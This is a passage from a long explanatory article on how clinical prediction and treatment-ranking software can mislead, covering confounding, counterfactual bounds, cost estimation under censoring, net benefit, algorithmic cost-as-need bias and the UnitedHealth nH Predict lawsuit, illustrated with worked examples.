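| Counterfactual | He took lisinopril and his pressure stayed high. Would amlodipine have worked? | Nothing, because he can't go back and start on amlodipine instead |

For a man with characteristics x who took drug b without success, the counterfactual probability that drug a would have worked is P(Y(a) = 1 | A = b, Y = 0, X = x). Most clinical prediction models give only a prognosis.

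### Low risk because of the treatment

A correct prognosis can still be a dangerous guide to treatment. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues evaluated machine-learning methods for predicting which hospital patients with pneumonia would die. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home and admit the rest. But patients with asthma were predicted to be low risk, a result that Caruana and colleagues examined in 2015. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) say the likely reason is that hospitals gave these patients intensive care and it worked.

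In a hypothetical hospital, 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under intensive care, but 20% would die if sent home. Among other pneumonia patients, 10% die in hospital. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else is accurate, but a rule that sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 6% would quadruple deaths among the patients with asthma. Testing the model on next year's admissions wouldn't reveal the danger if doctors kept giving patients with asthma intensive care.

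High predicted risk can mislead too. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, imagine a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but they would also gain most from palliative radiotherapy, because fast-growing tumours are more susceptible to it. A doctor who sees the short predicted survival might withhold radiotherapy, reasoning that these patients won't live long enough to benefit. They would then die early, and the prediction would still look accurate.

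### Causal blind spots

Van Geloven and colleagues trace such mistakes to "causal blind spots" in how developers handle treatment in the training data. Some patients in those data have already received the treatment that the model is meant to help clinicians decide on. Developers usually include treatment as a predictor, keep only the patients who had it (or only those who didn't), or ignore it, and each of these approaches has these blind spots.

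PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its inputs include whether the patient is already taking blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic pressure of 120, it gives a risk of 15%. Switching the medication input to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%, but stopping her tablets would not make her safer. People on the medication tend to have health problems that the model leaves out, such as an earlier diagnosis of hypertension. Her reading of 120 may also be partly due to the tablets, but the second calculation still uses 120.

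In 2020, the same kind of error nearly led France to leave smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people. A model fitted to the records of more than 17 million British adults showed a lower rate of COVID-19 death among smokers than non-smokers. The model adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it may have hidden part of the harm. Its developers warned against interpreting the result as causal.

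How patients enter the data can also create a false benefit. In several models of patients with heart conditions, obesity was associated with lower mortality. Patients who develop heart disease without being obese may have a more dangerous cause, such as a genetic one, which gaining weight would not remove.

Removing the treated patients does not solve the problem. If PREDICT's developers had used only people who were not on blood pressure medication, the model would still estimate about 11% for the 75-year-old woman, because it would have learned from healthier people. Keeping only treated patients creates a different problem, because the data then contain no examples of the alternative. EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery and was suggested as an aid in deciding whether to operate, yet everyone in its training data had the operation. A review of models for extracorporeal membrane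 oxygenation, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, found that all 58 studies included only patients who received it. In eleven of them, the stated main aim was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Treatments that begin after the prediction are easier to overlook. British family doctors use QRISK3, a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, to decide who should start a statin. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years. Suppose a group of similar patients has an 11% risk without statins, half of them start statins soon after the assessment, and the drug cuts the risk of those who take it by a quarter. The observed risk is then 0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 8.25%, or about 9.6%. If doctors offer statins only at a predicted risk of 10% or more, the next patient like this won't be offered one because earlier patients were treated.

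Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to specify the treatment conditions under which each prediction holds, such as "if this person does not start a statin". One such prediction may be enough to guide a decision, since a patient whose untreated risk is very low has little to gain from any drug. Ranking treatments, however, requires a prediction for each treatment on the list.

### Simulated futures

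Newer software simulates a patient's future over time instead of predicting one outcome. The largest example is Epic's Curiosity models, which Epic first called Comet. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained them on 115 billion events from 118 million patients (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025). The events include diagnoses, laboratory results, medication orders and the passage of time, each coded as one or more tokens from a vocabulary of 7,105. The model learns to predict the next token in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. To estimate a risk, it generates many possible continuations of the record. If 9 of 60 continuations include a stroke within two years, the estimated risk is 15%.

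The forecasts are good. The largest model predicted 30-day readmission with an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best model built for that task. For people starting a new diabetes drug, it also predicted most outcomes better than purpose-built models did. An obvious next step would be to add "metformin ordered" to the end of a patient's record, run the simulation, then repeat it with another drug and compare the results.

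That comparison would give how often success follows each order in records like this one, P(Y = 1 | A = a, history). For this to equal the success rate if all such patients got the drug, the history must contain every reason for the doctor's choice that also affects the outcome. Comet's training data left out clinical notes, images, allergies and vital signs, including blood pressure, the reading that most influences how doctors treat hypertension. Its medication orders also have no doses. A larger model would reproduce the patterns in these records more accurately, including those that arise because doctors give certain drugs to sicker people.

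Waxler and colleagues leave "what-if" questions, such as what would happen if a patient started metformin today, to future work. Epic describes the output as a view of "what is likely to happen next", which is a prognosis. In a later post, Epic (2026) lists uses from hospital resource planning to personalised care. A prognosis is enough for planning beds, since a manager needs to know how many patients to expect under usual care.

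Other developers try to simulate treatment directly. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, reviewed software that represents a patient's state and how it changes, in some cases in response to treatment. They screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition. Most research in the field was retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical. They warn that better simulation also makes it easier to produce futures that look plausible but are clinically wrong. *EHRWorld* (2026) describes its simulator as modelling patients through "a fully causal and dynamic process". But simulating the response to each treatment in sequence doesn't make that response causal if the training records omit why doctors gave the treatment. The more cautious *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) altered a few characteristics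 of patients admitted with COVID-19 but did not simulate different medications, because of "unresolved methodological challenges".

A simulation can at least be tested on artificial patients, for whom the true effect of treatment is known. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) did this for hypertension, generating each patient twice from the same starting point, once with drugs and once without. The drugs lowered systolic pressure by 20.48 mmHg, and the model's estimates were off by between 0.07 and 2.07 mmHg on average. Such a model can therefore learn a treatment effect when every patient appears both with and without the drugs, so that doctors' choices cannot distort the comparison. Real records contain no such pairs. A harder test would give the drugs mainly to patients with a poor outlook and leave the reason out of the model's data. *Admissible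 Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories* (2026), which describes another simulator, acknowledges that a plausible trajectory still needs causal assumptions and enough patients on each treatment.

### When records identify a treatment effect

Statisticians say that data *identify* an effect when an unlimited amount of such data would pin it down. Records of ordinary care do so under three conditions. Overlap is one. *Consistency* means that a patient who took drug a had the outcome Y(a), so "drug a" must mean the same thing in the records as in the recommendation. If half the amlodipine patients took 5 mg and half took 10 mg, the success rate describes a mixture that no doctor prescribes. The remaining condition is *no unmeasured confounding*, meaning that the record contains every reason for the choice that also affects the outcome. Together these give

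P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x) = P(Y(a) = 1 | A = a, X = x) = P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x).

The first equality holds only if there is no unmeasured confounding, so that the patients of type x who took drug a are typical of all patients of type x. The second follows from consistency. Overlap ensures that the last term can be calculated. The adjustment formulas for standardisation and weighting rely on this chain of equalities.

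A missing variable confounds a treatment comparison only if it is related to both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use the example of a study comparing surgery with radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Age affects survival, and older patients are less likely to get surgery, so the analysis has to account for age. A genetic variant that affects survival is not a confounder if no doctor knew about it when choosing the treatment. Researchers often draw these assumptions as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which makes it easier for clinicians to point out a missing arrow.

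An analyst can check overlap by counting patients and can look up doses, but can't use the same records to test for unmeasured confounding, because they don't contain the counterfactual outcomes. Specialised methods can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect even when a confounder wasn't recorded. One uses an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the choice of treatment but has no other connection to the outcome, such as which of two doctors with different habits was on duty. These methods replace one untestable assumption with another, which may or may not be more plausible.

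### One factor that nobody wrote down

Suppose an engine compares drugs A and B for 80-year-olds, 1,000 on each, who match on everything in the record. Doctors tend to give B to frail patients because they consider it gentler. They can see frailty in how a patient walks into the room, but nobody records it.

| Success rate | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patients | 70% of 800 | 75% of 400 |
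| Frail patients | 40% of 200 | 45% of 600 |
| Shown on the screen | 64% | 57% |

B is five points better for both kinds of patient, but the screen shows it as seven points worse. The 95% confidence interval for A's apparent advantage is about 3 to 11 points, so the wrong ranking is also statistically significant.

Frailty lowers success by 30 points on either drug, and the share of frail patients is 40 points higher on B. Multiplying these gives a distortion of 12 points in A's favour, so A appears to lead by seven points when it is actually five points worse. An analyst without data on frailty can't do this calculation, but can work out what A's lead would be after correcting for a missing factor of an assumed strength. This is called a *sensitivity analysis*.

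| If frailty lowers success by | and B has 10 points more frail patients | 20 points more | 40 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | A leads by 6 | A leads by 5 | A leads by 3 |
| 20 points | A leads by 5 | A leads by 3 | B leads by 1 |
| 30 points | A leads by 4 | A leads by 1 | B leads by 5 |

A common one-number summary is the *E-value*. Treatment fails in 43% of patients on B and 36% on A, a risk ratio (RR) of 1.19. The E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), or about 1.7. A missing factor could account for A's whole lead if it were associated with both the choice of drug and treatment failure by risk ratios of 1.7, but not if both associations were weaker. Frailty is three times as common among patients on B as among those on A and roughly doubles the risk of failure, so it is easily strong enough.

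Neither the table nor the E-value shows whether such a factor exists. A doctor who treats 80-year-olds may know. A research nurse could also assess frailty in the next 200 patients and see how unevenly doctors prescribe the drugs to frail and other patients. If the engine displayed "A leads by 7 points, but a 20-point effect of frailty could reverse this", the doctor could judge whether an effect that large is plausible.

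### How many patients would do better on A?

Randomisation removes the problem of hidden factors, but even a perfect trial doesn't answer the counterfactual question of how many patients would succeed on one treatment and fail on the other. If A succeeds in 50% of patients in a very large trial and B in 40%, the share who would succeed on A and fail on B could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

| Out of 100 patients | Fewest who need A | Most who need A |
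|---|---|---|
| Succeed on either drug | 40 | 0 |
| Succeed only on A | 10 | 50 |
| Succeed only on B | 0 | 40 |
| Succeed on neither | 50 | 10 |

Both columns give 50 successes on A and 40 on B, so the trial can't show which column is true. Enrolling more people doesn't help, because each person still gets only one drug. If the outcome is reversible, such as blood pressure, a patient can try the drugs in turn, which gives some indication of how that patient responds to each, but this isn't possible when the outcome is death.

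A doctor who can't tell the types apart should prefer A in either case, other things being equal. If the first column is true, a test that perfectly identified each patient's type would leave the success rate at 50%, since nobody needs B. If the second is true, the same test would raise the rate to 90%. A trial's average result therefore doesn't show whether personalising the treatment is worth the effort.

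### Narrowing the range with patients' choices

Mueller and Pearl (*Personalized decision making*, 2023) propose narrowing such ranges by combining a trial with observational data on the same population. Confounding is usually a problem, but it helps here because people's treatment choices can reflect hidden factors that also affect how they respond to it.

Their invented example is a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the results are nearly the same for men and women. Outside the trial, where people can choose, 70% of men and 70% of women take it. Among men, 70% of those who take the drug survive, and so do 70% of those who avoid it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive and 70% of those who avoid it.

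Of 1,000 men, 700 would choose the drug, and 490 of those survive on it. Based on the trial, 490 men would survive in total if all 1,000 took the drug. Subtracting the 490 choosers who survive leaves no survivors among the 300 who would have avoided it. Without the drug, 210 of those 300 survive. Based on the trial, 210 men would also survive in total if none of the 1,000 took the drug, so none of the 700 choosers would survive without it. The same steps work for women, whose total on the drug is 489.

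| Survivors per 1,000 | Would choose it: on drug | Would choose it: without | Would avoid it: on drug | Would avoid it: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 490 of 700 | 0 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
| Women | 189 of 700 | 0 of 700 | 300 of 300 | 210 of 300 |

So the drug would save 49% of men and kill 21%, while it would save 28% of women and kill none. The trial alone could not show this difference, because the drug raised average survival by 28 percentage points in both sexes. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should not hesitate to take the drug, while a man has a serious decision to make.

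The figures come out exactly only because of how the example is set up. In general the method gives a range. Let S₁ be the survival rate if everyone takes the drug, S₀ the rate if nobody does, and S the rate when people choose. The share whom the drug would save is at least the largest of

0, S₁ − S₀, S − S₀ and S₁ − S,

and at most the smallest of

- S₁
- 1 − S₀
- the share who chose the drug and survived, plus the share who avoided it and died
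- S₁ − S₀, plus the share who chose it and died, plus the share who avoided it and survived.

For men, S is 0.70, so the lower limit is 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49. The upper limit is S₁, also 0.49. If 60% of men had survived in both observational groups instead of 70%, the drug would save between 39% and 49% of them and kill between 11% and 21%.

Tian and Pearl (2000), who derived these limits in *Probabilities of Causation*, applied similar reasoning to an imaginary patient, Mr B, who has avoided a painkiller, survived his disease, and is considering starting the drug. Only 0.2% of the people who chose the drug died, but 1.6% of those assigned to it in a trial did. People who avoid the drug must therefore be at higher risk from it than the trial average, and Mr B's risk could be as high as 3.1%.

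### Does the split between saved and killed matter?

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call the approach "dangerously misguided" and reject its use in practice. They defend statistical decision theory, in which a doctor compares the expected outcomes of the available treatments and picks the best. In the example, a man who knows only his sex has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and 21% without it, so he should take it.

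On this view, learning that the 28-point gain is made up of 49% saved and 21% killed changes nothing. The average gain is always the share saved minus the share killed, and if every death counts the same, only that difference matters. The split matters only to someone who thinks a death caused by the drug is worse than a death the drug could have prevented. Suppose a doctor counts a death caused by the drug as three times as bad. The balance for men is then 0.49 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.14, so the doctor withholds the drug, and survival among men falls from 49% to 21%. Some people do judge harm from treatment more severely than harm from disease, and the maxim "first, do no harm" encourages this, but in this example it means accepting 28 more deaths per 100 men to avoid causing 21.

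Mueller and Pearl defended their position in a commentary on related work by Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud. They argued that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies" and compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which engineers use to analyse real quantities. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answered that Mueller and Pearl had compared the counterfactual and conventional analyses unfairly, because they used the observational data only in the counterfactual one.

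The conventional analysis can also use people's choices, by treating the drug a patient would have chosen as one more characteristic. Among men who would avoid the drug, 70% survive without it and none with it. This is an ordinary average effect, and a doctor could identify the group by asking. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, in general, when the two data sources can properly be combined, the counterfactual analysis detects harm exactly when the average effect is harmful among either the people who would choose the treatment or those who would not. The average effects are also more useful to the doctor in this example, because they show which men to treat. Giving the drug only to the 700 men who would choose it saves 490 of them and keeps it from the other 300, whom it would harm on average, so 70% of all the men survive.

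Their paper also cites a result by Dawid and Senn on when the combined data give exact figures instead of a range. This happens only if, both among patients who would choose the drug and among those who would avoid it, either taking it or not taking it leads to certain death or certain survival. In the example, every man would have died if he had made the opposite choice, but real patients can seldom predict so accurately how a drug they haven't tried will affect them.

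A counterfactual analysis therefore detects no harm that a conventional analysis of the same data would miss. Sarvet and Stensrud's proof doesn't resolve the moral question of how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. It does suggest an easy improvement to ranking engines. The software could ask the doctor and patient which treatment they would pick before it shows them the list, and analysts could later use the answers as clues to information missing from the record.

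The larger obstacle for an engine is that the method needs a trial, and doctors mostly consult engines when no trial exists. With records alone, the lower limit on the share who benefit is always zero, and the range for the men in the example would be 0% to 58%. An engine could substitute its adjusted estimates for the trial results, but those are valid only if the records contain every reason for the choice of treatment that also affects the outcome. In that case, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice gives no further information about how they would respond, so it can't narrow the range. If drugs A and B succeed in 50% and 40% of such patients, the share who would succeed only on A is again between 10% and 50%.

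## Estimating cost and weighing it against success

Some engines show an expected cost beside each treatment's chance of success. That cost is also a potential outcome, so comparing costs has all the problems of comparing success. It also has problems of its own, starting with ambiguity about what the recorded cost measures.

### What counts as a cost, and who bears it

A *charge* is the price on the hospital's bill, which American insurers seldom pay in full. The *amount paid* is what the insurer and the patient pay. The *resource cost* is what the provider spends on staff, drugs, beds and equipment. In this invented example, the figure the engine uses determines which of two treatments for the same condition is cheaper.

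| | Clinic injections | Tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on the bill | $9,000 | $4,000 |
| Insurer pays | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| Patient pays | $100 | $900 |
| Provider spends | $2,500 | $2,900 |

Tablets have a lower charge and cost the insurer less, but injections cost the patient and the provider less. Injections also cost less for the insurer and patient combined ($3,100, against $3,300 for tablets).

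Researchers normally state whose costs they count. *Cost‐effectiveness of second‐line ipilimumab for metastatic melanoma* covers costs to Ontario's public payer, including hospital stays, emergency visits, home care, long-term care and publicly funded drugs. This total leaves out a patient's lost wages. *Provider cost of treating oral potentially malignant disorders and oral cancer* counts costs to Malaysia's public hospitals. A cost on a doctor's screen also needs to be labeled with whose costs it includes and the period it covers. An operation that costs $20,000 and then $500 a year is more expensive in total than a drug at $4,000 a year until almost six years have passed.

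### A few very expensive patients

Suppose 95 of 100 patients on a treatment cost $10,000 each, and the other five have complications and cost $250,000 each. The median cost is $10,000 and the mean is $22,000. An insurer that budgeted by the median would have less than half the money it needed, so an engine meant to inform spending has to estimate the mean. But the mean depends heavily on how many patients in the sample have complications, and one more would raise it by $2,400. With 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about $12,000 to $32,000. Estimating the difference between two such treatments to within $1,000 would take about 21,000 patients on each.

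A small group of patients may include no expensive cases. With the same 5% risk, 21% of groups of 30 patients contain none, and these groups have an average cost of $10,000. If ten treatments all carry this risk and the records cover 30 patients on each, there is a 91% chance that at least one treatment will look less than half as expensive as it is, and an engine that sorts by cost will rank one of these first.

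Taking logarithms reduces the skew, but averaging the logged costs and converting back gives about $11,700 here, which is close to the median rather than the mean. Skew makes ordinary averages noisy but doesn't bias them. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Chen, Bang and Hoch, 2024) cites simulations in which standard regression handled strongly skewed costs in samples as small as 100, although its confidence intervals were slightly too wide. But real costs can be more skewed than simulated ones.

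### When follow-up ends before the bills do

Many patients' records stop while their costs are still accumulating. For example, care for each of 100 people might cost $10,000 in any year they survive and $50,000 in the year they die. Twenty die in the first year. Forty of the 80 survivors enrolled late, so their records stop there. Ten of the other 40 die in the second year. If the 40 missing patients died at the same rate, the true average cost over two years is $34,000 per person.

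| Method | Average two-year cost |
|---|---|
| Add up whatever the records contain | $26,000 |
| Use only the 60 patients with complete records | $36,700 |
| Weight for censoring | $34,000 |

The lowest figure leaves out the second-year costs of 40 people. The highest includes everyone who died in the first year but only half of those who lived longer, so it gives too much weight to the high costs of patients who died early. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events*, advise against both methods.

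*Weighting for censoring* works like propensity weighting, but uses the probability that a patient is still under observation. Half of the first-year survivors remained, so each dollar recorded in the second year counts as two. The records show $1.8 million in the first year and $0.8 million in the second, so the estimated total is 1.8 + 2 × 0.8 = $3.4 million, or $34,000 per patient. *Real world costs and cost-effectiveness of Rituximab for diffuse large B-cell lymphoma* describes this calculation for a series of shorter intervals, and the Ontario melanoma study used intervals of 30 days. The method assumes that the patients who left resemble those who stayed. If dying patients moved away to be cared for by relatives, the weighted figure would be too low.

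The usual methods for censored survival times don't work if an analyst replaces years with dollars. They assume that the time when a patient's follow-up ends is unrelated to how long that patient would have lived. If two patients' records both stop at 12 months, one after $60,000 of spending and the other after $6,000, the first patient will probably also have the higher total cost by the time of death. The cost recorded when follow-up ends therefore predicts the final cost, even if the time when it ends doesn't predict survival. Statisticians call this *induced informative censoring*.

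Chen and colleagues tested the options on 2,000 simulated heart patients, about half of whom had incomplete records over a ten-year period. They measured benefit in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which count a year in good health as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. Because they had generated the data, they could compare each estimate with the result from complete records.

| Method | Extra cost of new treatment | Extra QALYs | Cost per QALY |
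|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the censoring | $3,800 | 0.59 | $6,440 |
| Drop incomplete records | $3,340 | 0.86 | $3,880 |
| Weight the complete records | $2,550 | 0.95 | $2,680 |
| Weight year by year | $2,490 | 0.98 | $2,540 |
| Complete data | $2,420 | 1.03 | $2,350 |

A health service willing to pay up to $6,000 per QALY would have rejected the treatment based on the estimate in the top row, though its true cost per QALY was well under half that limit. Weighting year by year also reduced the standard errors by 8% to 20%, because it uses the costs that patients incurred before their records stopped.

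### Treatments that look cheap because patients die

Weighting accounts for missing bills, but a treatment can still look inexpensive because its patients died sooner. If care costs $20,000 for each year a patient is alive, and patients live four more years on average with treatment A and two with treatment B, the average costs are $80,000 and $40,000. Both figures are correct, but B costs $40,000 less only because its patients die two years earlier on average. A list sorted from lowest to highest cost would put B first.

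The remedy is to analyse cost and survival together. If the decision-maker values a year of life at $50,000, A is worth 4 × $50,000 − $80,000 = $120,000 and B is worth $60,000. Health economists call these amounts the *net benefit* of each treatment. If the decision-maker values a year at less than $20,000, B has the higher net benefit, because each extra year of life from A costs $20,000.

A joint analysis also gives a better margin of error. People who live longer usually cost more, so an estimate that is too high for survival tends to be too high for cost as well, and the two errors partly cancel in the net benefit. *On the censored cost-effectiveness analysis using copula information* gives the variance as

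λ²σₑ² + σ_c² − 2λσₑ_c,

where λ is the value of a year of life, σₑ and σ_c are the standard errors of the extra survival and extra cost, and σₑ_c is their covariance. With λ at $50,000, standard errors of 0.2 years and $5,000, and a correlation of 0.8, the 95% margin is about ±$13,000. An analyst who treated the errors as unrelated would get ±$22,000. A *copula*, in that paper's title, is a function that describes how two quantities vary together, whatever the shape of each one's distribution.

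A study can also stop measuring costs and benefits at different events. Liu and Chen give the example of MADIT-CRT, a trial of a cardiac device that measured benefit as the time until heart failure or death but counted costs until death. Stopping the cost count at heart failure would leave out the cost of treating the complication the device was meant to prevent. In a related trial, MADIT-II, researchers stopped collecting costs early for some patients but continued to follow their survival. Liu and Chen's regression method handles both situations and, unlike earlier methods for them, can adjust for patients' characteristics.

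### Sicker patients cost more on any treatment

Confounding affects cost estimates as well as success rates. In the invented blood pressure example, 80% of the amlodipine patients had severe disease, compared with 20% of those on hydrochlorothiazide. If mild cases cost $5,000 a year and severe cases $15,000 on either drug, the averages are $13,000 for amlodipine and $7,000 for hydrochlorothiazide. The screen would show amlodipine costing $6,000 a year more, although the two drugs cost the same for patients with equally severe disease.

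The adjustments used for success rates also work for costs, and Chen and colleagues combine a doubly robust estimator with weighting for censoring. But cost estimates may need to adjust for more variables. A patient's insurance plan can influence which drug the doctor picks and what the pharmacy gets paid, even if it has no effect on blood pressure. Leaving it out would bias the cost comparison but not the success comparison. Liu and Chen's method allows a different set of variables for each.

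### Putting a price on success

For a treatment that either succeeds or fails, the formula is

net benefit = λ × P(success) − cost,

where λ is now the value the decision-maker places on one success. Suppose A succeeds in 70% of patients at $30,000 and B in 60% at $18,000. For every 100 patients, A costs $1.2 million more and produces ten more successes, so each extra success costs $120,000. B has the higher net benefit if a success is worth less than that, and A if it is worth more.

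| Value of a success | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | A, if it really succeeds in 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $40,000 | $42,000 | $36,000 |
| $150,000 | $75,000 | $72,000 | $69,000 |
| $250,000 | $145,000 | $132,000 | $135,000 |

The last column shows the result if confounding inflated A's advantage by four points. The true advantage is then six points, and each extra success costs $12,000 / 0.06 = $200,000. A buyer who values a success at $150,000 would switch from A to B. An error of four points is small for observational data, but it raises the cost per extra success by two-thirds. Chance alone can change that cost even more. If the confidence interval for A's advantage ran from 2 to 18 points, the cost per extra success could be anywhere from $67,000 to $600,000.

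As the difference in success approaches zero, the cost per extra success grows without limit. The ratio can also be ambiguous, because a treatment that is ten points better and $12,000 cheaper has the same ratio, −$120,000, as one that is ten points worse and $12,000 more expensive. Net benefit avoids both problems, which is why Chen and colleagues prefer it. They suggest calculating it over a range of values of λ and plotting the probability that the treatment is worth its cost at each value.

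Ranking treatments by successes per dollar avoids having to choose λ, but it favors cheap treatments that rarely work. A $1,000 treatment that succeeds in 10% of patients yields ten successes per $100,000, compared with 3.3 for B and 2.3 for A, so the engine would recommend it over both.

A single λ also can't settle which treatment is better, because the patient and the insurer pay different amounts. If an insured patient pays $500 for either treatment, A is better for the patient at any positive value of success, but it is better for the insurer only if a success is worth more than $120,000. Whoever programs a single ranking chooses between the patient's interests and the insurer's, and the doctor should know which they chose.

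### Treatment rules with a cost or a budget

Some researchers build cost into the treatment rule itself. Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, had a program search for a list of if-then rules that scored highest on

λ₁ × average outcome − λ₂ × average cost of tests − λ₃ × average cost of treatment.

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ reflect how much each part matters to the user. In the asthma example, someone with a positive breathing test, a history of asthma and a bad cough gets the more expensive controller drugs. The program then applies the next rule to everyone else, and patients who match no rule get cheaper quick-relief treatment. The cost includes the tests each patient needs. If the first rule needs a $50 test and the next one a $200 test, a patient who matches the first rule costs $50 to assess, while everyone else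 needs both tests and costs at least $250. The search therefore favours short lists with cheap tests near the top.

Lakkaraju and Rudin reported that their method achieved better outcomes at much lower cost than competing methods on records of asthma treatment and judges' bail decisions. They estimated these outcomes from the records with a doubly robust formula, which does not correct for unmeasured confounding. They also assumed that a given treatment costs the same for every patient.

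Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2021) drop that last assumption in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*. They consider a hospital with too few intensive care beds and two types of patient. Intensive care raises survival by ten percentage points for type A patients, who stay 20 days, and by five points for type B patients, who stay five days. With 100 beds, the hospital can admit five new type A patients a day, which saves 0.5 lives on average, or 20 type B patients, which saves one. A rule based on benefit alone would admit type A patients and so save fewer lives.

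They prove that with a fixed budget the best rule gives each type of patient x a priority score,

ρ(x) = expected gain from treatment / expected extra cost of treatment,

and treats people from the highest score downwards until the money runs out or treatment stops helping. This ratio doesn't have the flaw of successes per dollar, because here the choice is whether to treat each patient with one given treatment, and money saved on one patient pays for another. The budget also implies a value for λ. Treating everyone whose score exceeds 1/λ is the same as treating everyone for whom the net benefit of treatment is positive, so a hospital that runs out of money at a score of one success per $80,000 is in effect valuing a success at $80,000.

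The gain and the extra cost in the score are both treatment effects, so estimating them still requires a randomised trial or records that meet the conditions for identifying such effects.

The problem becomes harder when treatment comes in several intensities. *Precedence-Aware Resource Allocation* (2026) analyses this case assuming that each step up in intensity costs the same, and suggests that unequal costs would often make it better to treat several people partially than a few people fully. For example, suppose full treatment costs $10,000 and adds 12 percentage points to a patient's chance of success, while a lighter version costs $4,000 and adds eight. A hospital with $10,000 could treat one patient fully for a gain of 12 points, or two patients partially for a combined gain of 16 points, with $2,000 left over. With a larger budget, the best plan may change for patients already in it,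 so the hospital can't always continue down the same list.

### When predicted cost stands in for need

American health systems use commercial software to identify patients whose complex needs call for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, which gave each patient a risk score. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

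*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* describes a program that predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Its users treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have less access to care. If a patient's diabetes goes untreated because they can't get appointments, they have few medical bills, and the program predicts a low cost. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for extra help, and according to the paper, removing the disparity would raise the figure to 46.5%.

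The program predicted the wrong thing, so more accurate cost predictions would not have helped. A similar error can occur when a ranking engine estimates a treatment's cost from patients who had trouble getting care. If they missed follow-up visits because the clinic was too far away, the treatment looks cheap, and the engine may present the missing care as a saving.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

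Many older patients need weeks of nursing and rehabilitation after leaving hospital, known as post-acute care. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long each patient will need it. The tool comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary that UnitedHealth renamed Home & Community Care in 2024 (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the tool compares each new patient with about six million others. Its estimate is a prognosis, so it doesn't show what would happen to a patient whose coverage ended on the predicted day.

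In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the US insurance programme for older people. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

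The "90% error rate" often quoted from the lawsuit over nH Predict is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients who were denied appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials might all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but frail patients with strong cases may give up.

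Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites press reports of internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. If the target applied to each patient and not just to the average, a stay projected at 17 days could differ from the projection by only about four hours. Applying it to each patient would be statistically indefensible, because even a perfect forecast of the average is too short for many patients. It would also spoil the records for later use, because stays would match the forecasts whether or not the patients had recovered.

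A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The finding doesn't show how many of the extra denials were due to the tool, or how many were wrong.

UnitedHealth denies liability and says the idea that nH Predict makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise." The court has not ruled on whether it does. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims under state law but allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. Both depend on the company's written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims, so the case could end without a ruling on whether the estimates were accurate. In March 2026, Magistrate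 Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. The order excluded the tool's source code and data.

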